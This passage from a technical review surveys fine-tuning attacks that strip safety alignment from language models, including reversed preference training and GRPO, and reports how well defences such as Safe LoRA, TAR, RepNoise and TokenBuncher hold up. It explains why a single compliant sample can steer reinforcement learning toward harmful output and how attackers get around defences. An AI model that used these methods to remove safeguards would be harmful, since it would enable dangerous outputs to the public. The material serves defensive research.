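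A strong enough penalty would protect the model, but it would also limit how much honest customers could improve it. If a customer rewards the model that refuses 99% of the time with 1 for complying and 0 for refusing, the odds rule requires a β of about 0.6 to keep the refusal rate at 95% or above. With that β, a reward of 1 for correct answers can multiply an honest customer's odds of getting one by only about 5.2, so a model that solves 10% of that customer's problems could reach only about 37%.

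The provider can avoid much of this drawback by applying the penalty only on its own harmful prompts. SafeGrad's safety loss does this and needs very little data. With ten safety examples, the harmful score was 4.6%, compared with 31.5% when the model was trained to imitate written refusals.

### Correcting the weights after training

A provider can also leave the customer's training unchanged and edit the resulting weights. *Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) starts from the difference between the weights of an aligned model and an unaligned one, which roughly captures what alignment changed. In each layer, it projects the customer's LoRA update onto the space defined by this difference, and replaces the original update with the projected one if the two are too dissimilar. The method needs no extra data or training. After SFT on 100 harmful examples, the corrected Llama-2-7B-Chat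 had a harmfulness score of 1.055 on a scale from 1 (safest) to 5 (most harmful).

This method has a gap that matters for reversal in particular. A projection keeps movement in both directions along a line, so an update that exactly undid the alignment would pass through an exact projection unchanged. Real attacks don't undo the alignment that exactly, and the method does have some effect on them.

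Liu and colleagues applied Safe LoRA to a Llama-3-8B model after their GRPO attack. At the more effective of two settings, it lowered the average harmfulness score from 4.96 to 3.33 out of 5 and the general usefulness score from 7.73 to 7.40 out of 10. The harmfulness score had been 1.15 before the attack, so Safe LoRA reversed a little under half of the increase. It lowered the harmfulness score by almost as much after GRPO (1.63) as after SFT (1.69), so this test barely supports Liu and colleagues' conclusion that existing defences are much weaker against GRPO than against SFT.

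### Repairing a corrupted model

A provider that discovers an attack can throw the corrupted model away, because it still has the original weights. Repair matters when the provider wants to keep what the customer's legitimate training added. Repair is hard, according to *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026), because the provider may not know which examples caused the damage, how they changed the model or whether the customer will fine-tune it again.

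Liu and colleagues tried to repair their attacked Llama-3-8B model by training it with GRPO on the same prompts as the attack, but rewarding refusals. Attack success barely changed, from 96.86% to 96.48%, while general usefulness fell from 7.73 to 2.73. The average harmfulness score fell to 4.67. The model was still highly harmful by either measure, but the two results are inconsistent, because the average could not be below 4.85 if 96.48% of responses scored 5.

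The same safety training worked on a DeepSeek model that had never received dedicated safety alignment, cutting attack success from 29.05% to 0.36%. One possible reason for the difference is that GRPO can only reinforce refusals that the model sometimes produces. The DeepSeek model usually avoided fully harmful answers, whereas the attacked Llama model almost never did.

DPO doesn't have this limitation, because the provider supplies the refusals. It generally did best in Zhang and colleagues' repair tests, though none of those models had been through a GRPO attack. The failed repair is therefore evidence against only one method on one attacked model. A provider might do better by training on written refusals before returning to reinforcement learning.

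## Can model weights be made to resist it after release?

Two recent defences have withstood harmful reinforcement learning, but only in tests by the researchers who designed them. Outside researchers have broken several older defences.

Once a model's weights are public, the attacker runs the training alone, so the developer can no longer penalize harmful outputs or add its own refusals to the training data. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that users can also switch off any filter that ships with the model. The developer can't monitor how people use their copies or recall them, and users were downloading gpt-oss-120b more than 3 million times a month when the paper was written. So any lasting protection has to be in the weights themselves.

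Casper and colleagues also say that enough fine-tuning can undo the safeguards of any model, so a defence can only increase the computing time an attack needs. If the base model is also public, this helps only up to the time needed to teach the base model to follow instructions, because beyond that an attacker can start from the base model instead. Feng, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *TokenBuncher*, report that their attacks took between 1 and 2 hours on a single high-end graphics processor (GPU). Other developers took 500 to 2,560 GPU-hours to teach a base model to follow instructions, with no safety training.

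### Defences built against supervised fine-tuning

RepNoise tries to remove the harmful information that ordinary safety training leaves in the model. It comes from Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, whose first author also led the paper that named reverse preference attacks. Before release, the developer trains the model to minimise

loss on harmless text + α × (distance of harmful activations from random noise) − β × (loss on harmful answers)

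Activations are the numbers a model computes while processing text, and α and β set the relative importance of the terms. The first term preserves the model's ordinary abilities. The second pushes the activations for harmful text towards random noise, so that later training has less to recover. The third makes harmful answers less likely.

Rosati and colleagues tested defences on Llama-2-7B-Chat by applying supervised fine-tuning on harmful answers. In their strongest attack, a classifier's average harmfulness score rose from 0.05 to 0.73 without a defence and to 0.12 with RepNoise. Extra training on refusals gave no protection (0.74), and neither did a version of RepNoise without the noise term (0.77).

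TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, rehearses the attack. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeat three steps:

1. Copy the current model and run a short SFT attack on the copy.
2. Measure how far the attacked copy still prefers refusals to harmful answers, using the DPO loss with the correct labels.
3. Use the gradient of that loss to update the original model, along with a second loss that preserves ordinary ability.

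Ordinary DPO trains the model to prefer refusals, while TAR aims to preserve that preference after an attack. Calculating exactly how each change to the original weights would alter the attack's outcome is impractical, so TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights and applies the gradient computed on the attacked copy directly to the original.

TAR protected refusals only slightly. Across five SFT attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average attack success rate was 63.9% with TAR and 72.5% without it, and TAR lowered the MT-Bench score from 8.1 to 6.3. TAR did much better in a separate experiment on suppressing knowledge, where the model was trained to make its predictions as uncertain as possible after an attack. After up to 26 attacks, the protected model averaged 35.2% on multiple-choice biosecurity questions, compared with 70.5% for the original model and 25% for guessing.

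Three other defences also prepare for a simulated attack or set a trap for a real one:

- Booster simulates one harmful training step and, as *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* explains, steers the model towards weights where such a step makes little progress.
- CTRAP prepares the model so that harmful fine-tuning makes its general language ability collapse.
- SEAM trains the model so that the gradients for harmful and harmless tasks point in opposite directions, which means that learning one damages the other.

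### Why these defences may not stop reinforcement learning

A defender can simulate an SFT attack with harmful answers similar to the attacker's. Under GRPO, however, the model learns from responses that change as the model changes.

Suppose that GRPO samples four responses to a harmful request, and the attacker scores each refusal 0 and each compliant answer 1. Four refusals would teach the model nothing. If one response complies, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433, which gives these normalised scores, or advantages:

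- compliant answer: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ 1.73
- each refusal: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58

One compliant answer in a group is therefore enough to push the model towards compliance. If a model complies 1% of the time, about 4% of groups of four answers will contain at least one.

Refusing every time may not be enough either, because many attackers use a graded score. Suppose three refusals score 0 and a fourth, which includes a slightly useful detail, scores 0.01. Dividing by the standard deviation makes this small gap count as much as a large one, so the advantages are again 1.73 for the fourth refusal and −0.58 for the others. Training then favours the more revealing refusal, and the next round can build on it.

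*Fight Fire with Fire* (Cao, 2025) shows a model under a GRPO attack that first refused a request outright, later refused but added some tips, and eventually gave instructions. A defence against this attack has to make the sampled responses so similar that the attacker has no basis for preferring one over another.

### Short, uniform refusals

Cao's defence, Reward Neutralization, uses GRPO to train the model to refuse in as few words as possible. The developer gives the highest reward to a bare refusal and a lower one to any refusal that includes an explanation or technical detail. An attacker who later samples several responses should get near-identical refusals with near-identical scores.

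Cao tested it on three open-weight models in two harm domains, biochemical hazards and cybercrime. A reward model scored harmfulness from 0 to 10, and the table shows the scores after 200 steps of a GRPO attack.

| Model | Undefended | Reward Neutralization |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 9.0 | 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9 | 2.0 |
| Ministral-8B | 7.3 | 0.0 |

The evidence is thin. Cao used only 20 test prompts per domain and trained the defence separately for each domain, so protection in one may not carry over to another. The defended Qwen model's score was also still rising, from 0.1 after 50 steps to 1.5 after 100 and 2.0 after 200.

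Cao reports no test of ordinary ability, which makes the low scores hard to interpret. One defended model answered a request about a toxic gas with "As a responsible Bulletin Premiere Saved." The answer is harmless but nonsensical, and the undefended model's answer to the same request was barely coherent. Some of the low scores may therefore reflect damage to the model rather than a lasting tendency to refuse.

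### Low entropy and hidden noise

TokenBuncher, the defence that Feng and colleagues propose, works on the probabilities from which a model samples its responses. Entropy measures how spread out these probabilities are. For the next token it is

H = −Σ p(v) · log p(v)

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. If two tokens are equally likely, H is 0.69. If one has a probability of 99%, H falls to 0.056, and at 99.99% it is about 0.001. A model with very low entropy on a harmful prompt gives almost the same response every time.

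Feng and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, low entropy limits how fast reinforcement learning can change the model:

size of the gradient ≤ C × √(average entropy)

The constant C depends on the largest possible reward, the strength of the KL penalty and how sensitive the model's outputs are to its weights. The limit scales with the square root of entropy, so cutting entropy from 0.69 to 0.001 lowers it only by a factor of about 26. The theorem assumes that the attacked model is still close to its starting point. It limits only the average gradient, so although low entropy makes groups with one compliant answer rare, such a group can still produce a large step.

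The simplest version of the idea, which minimised entropy directly on a set of harmful prompts, only partly worked. It lowered Qwen2.5-7B's StrongREJECT harmful score after a GRPO attack from 78.59% to 42.49%. The low entropy did not carry over to all of the attacker's prompts, and some sampled responses still earned high rewards.

TokenBuncher therefore uses reinforcement learning for the defence as well. The model samples responses to harmful prompts and gets a higher reward for lower entropy. Sampling exposes the defence to unusual responses that a fixed dataset would miss. On harmless prompts, the reward instead keeps the model close to its original probabilities.

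Low entropy makes every alternative to a refusal unlikely, but harmful words can still be the most likely of these, so they quickly take over once an attack weakens the refusal. TokenBuncher's second part, the Token Noiser, scrambles this ordering. On harmful prompts, it trains the model to give 99% of the probability to the refusal's next token and to spread the other 1% at random over the rest of the vocabulary. An attack that moves probability away from the refusal then amplifies the noise, and the model begins to produce gibberish.

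Feng and colleagues compared TokenBuncher with four of the defences built against SFT, and the table gives their results for Qwen2.5-7B. The harmful scores are for StrongREJECT, and the other columns show the side effects of each defence before any attack. The last column gives the share of safe but suspicious-sounding requests that the model answered.

| Defence | Harmful score after GRPO | GSM8K (maths) | MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | Safe requests answered |
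|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.59% | 89.4% | 57.2% | 98.4% |
| RepNoise | 75.40% | 77.0% | 50.2% | 44.4% |
| SEAM | 71.88% | 36.4% | 47.1% | 59.6% |
| CTRAP | 68.69% | 60.2% | 27.6% | 80.0% |
| Booster | 57.19% | 69.0% | 44.2% | 75.6% |
| TokenBuncher | 0.32% | 87.6% | 56.1% | 96.0% |

The older defences considerably damaged the model and gave little protection. Feng and colleagues used each method's default settings, so careful tuning might reduce the damage and improve the protection. TokenBuncher lowered none of the three ability measures by more than 2.4 points, and its harmful score stayed below 2% on both HarmBench and StrongREJECT for three models and four reinforcement learning algorithms.

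A model's refusal rate before the attack did not predict how well it would resist the attack. The Qwen model initially gave no unsafe answers on StrongREJECT with CTRAP, Booster or TokenBuncher, but after the attack its harmful score was above 57% with either CTRAP or Booster. This fits the GRPO example, in which rare lapses or small differences between refusals are enough for the attack to make progress.

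The noise matters most against an attacker who knows about the defence. When Feng and colleagues added a reward for higher entropy to the attack, the harmful score was 71.88% without the Token Noiser and 1.60% with it. Under the standard attack, both versions had harmful scores below 3%, but the version without noise answered 47% of hostile technical questions correctly, compared with 8% for the full version.

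### Where TokenBuncher weakens

These results overstate the defence's strength because the prompts used to train it came from the same dataset of unsafe questions as those used in the main attack. Feng and colleagues also tried attacks with unfamiliar prompts. Slang and misspellings made little difference, with a harmful score of 1.60% on StrongREJECT. The score rose to 14.06% when the attack data placed harmful requests inside role-play and invented scenarios.

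Adding a tenth of the unfamiliar prompts to the defence's training data brought the score back to zero. A provider that hasn't released the weights could make that fix, but a developer that has released them can't update the copies people already have, so it would have to anticipate the attacker's data before release.

An attacker can also start with SFT, which doesn't depend on what the model samples, and then use reinforcement learning. Feng and colleagues found that this could restore harmful answers, but that the model's maths ability fell in the process. Adding part of SEAM to TokenBuncher made the loss of ability much steeper. Against this attack, the defence therefore relies on making the model less useful rather than on preserving refusals. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who accepts this loss can still get harmful text, and some harmful tasks, such as writing abuse,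 need little reasoning ability.

Reversed DPO and ORPO may expose the same weakness. Both train on prewritten harmful answers, so they have examples to learn from even when the model's outputs have low entropy. Feng and colleagues ran DPO on a defended model, but with ordinary preference data, to check that the protection survived benign training. Neither TokenBuncher's results nor Cao's show what would happen under DPO with reversed labels.

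### Tests by outside researchers

Defences often do worse when someone other than their designers attacks them. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites a review which found that papers on new defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while the best result under outside testing was several hundred.

Their own benchmark lets the attacker try repeatedly, as a real attacker could. For each combination of model and attack, it tries 40 versions of the attack and keeps the most harmful one that lowers the model's MMLU-Pro score by no more than 10%. This limit matters for defences that work by making the model collapse, because an attacker can look for settings that avoid the collapse.

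Hossain and colleagues trained seven defences into Llama-3-8B-Instruct and two other models, and scored their answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly they complied. After malicious attacks, the Llama model's average score was 0.85 without a defence and 0.79 with TAR, which had no effect on the other two models. With either Booster or SDD (which is designed to degrade the model under malicious training), the scores for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B stayed within 0.04 of their undefended scores.

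They also tested the protected model that TAR's designers released. Its worst score was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's, but its MMLU-Pro accuracy before any attack was about 18%, compared with 45% for the original model. Much of the apparent protection may therefore come from the model being less capable.

Booster did better against a much weaker attack, which used few training steps and only 2% harmful data. This attack resembles a customer getting a few harmful examples past a fine-tuning service's filter. After Hossain and colleagues tuned Booster's settings, it cut the score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full attack, which anyone with the weights could run, the score was at least 0.82 for every version of Booster and TAR that they tuned.

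*TamperBench* doesn't include reinforcement learning attacks, and it doesn't test Reward Neutralization or TokenBuncher. Its results are a reason to be cautious about both defences, but not direct evidence against either.

Released weights can also be attacked without any fine-tuning. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) used such attacks to raise attack success against TAR and SEAM from below 10% in most tests to between 16% and 96%.

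### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

A different approach is to remove dangerous material from the pre-training data, so that a model can produce less of it even without refusals. This targets π_ref, the probability of a response before the attack, in the formula for the RLHF optimum. If an attack multiplies the odds of a response by 403, as in the earlier worked example, a correct answer that began with a probability of one in a million would still appear only about 0.04% of the time. A GRPO attacker would also be unlikely to sample it in the first place.

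*Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 paper by O'Brien and colleagues, tested filtering training data. Casper and colleagues, who include O'Brien, report that this greatly reduced what models knew about biological risks. The filter used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, but it also removed many harmless documents.

Casper and colleagues note that Wallace and colleagues found one version of filtering ineffective for gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can give more durable protection when it covers a whole field of science or engineering, but not when it targets a narrow topic or a general tendency such as toxicity or refusing harmful requests. It would therefore do little to stop a reverse preference attack from making a model write racist speeches, which need no specialist knowledge. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders use the same knowledge, so removing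 it could make the model less useful for legitimate work.

Developers also have to filter the data before the most expensive stage of training, and they may discover a mistake only at the end. An attacker can supply some of the missing knowledge through further training or web search, which helped the retrained gpt-oss-120b with biology questions.
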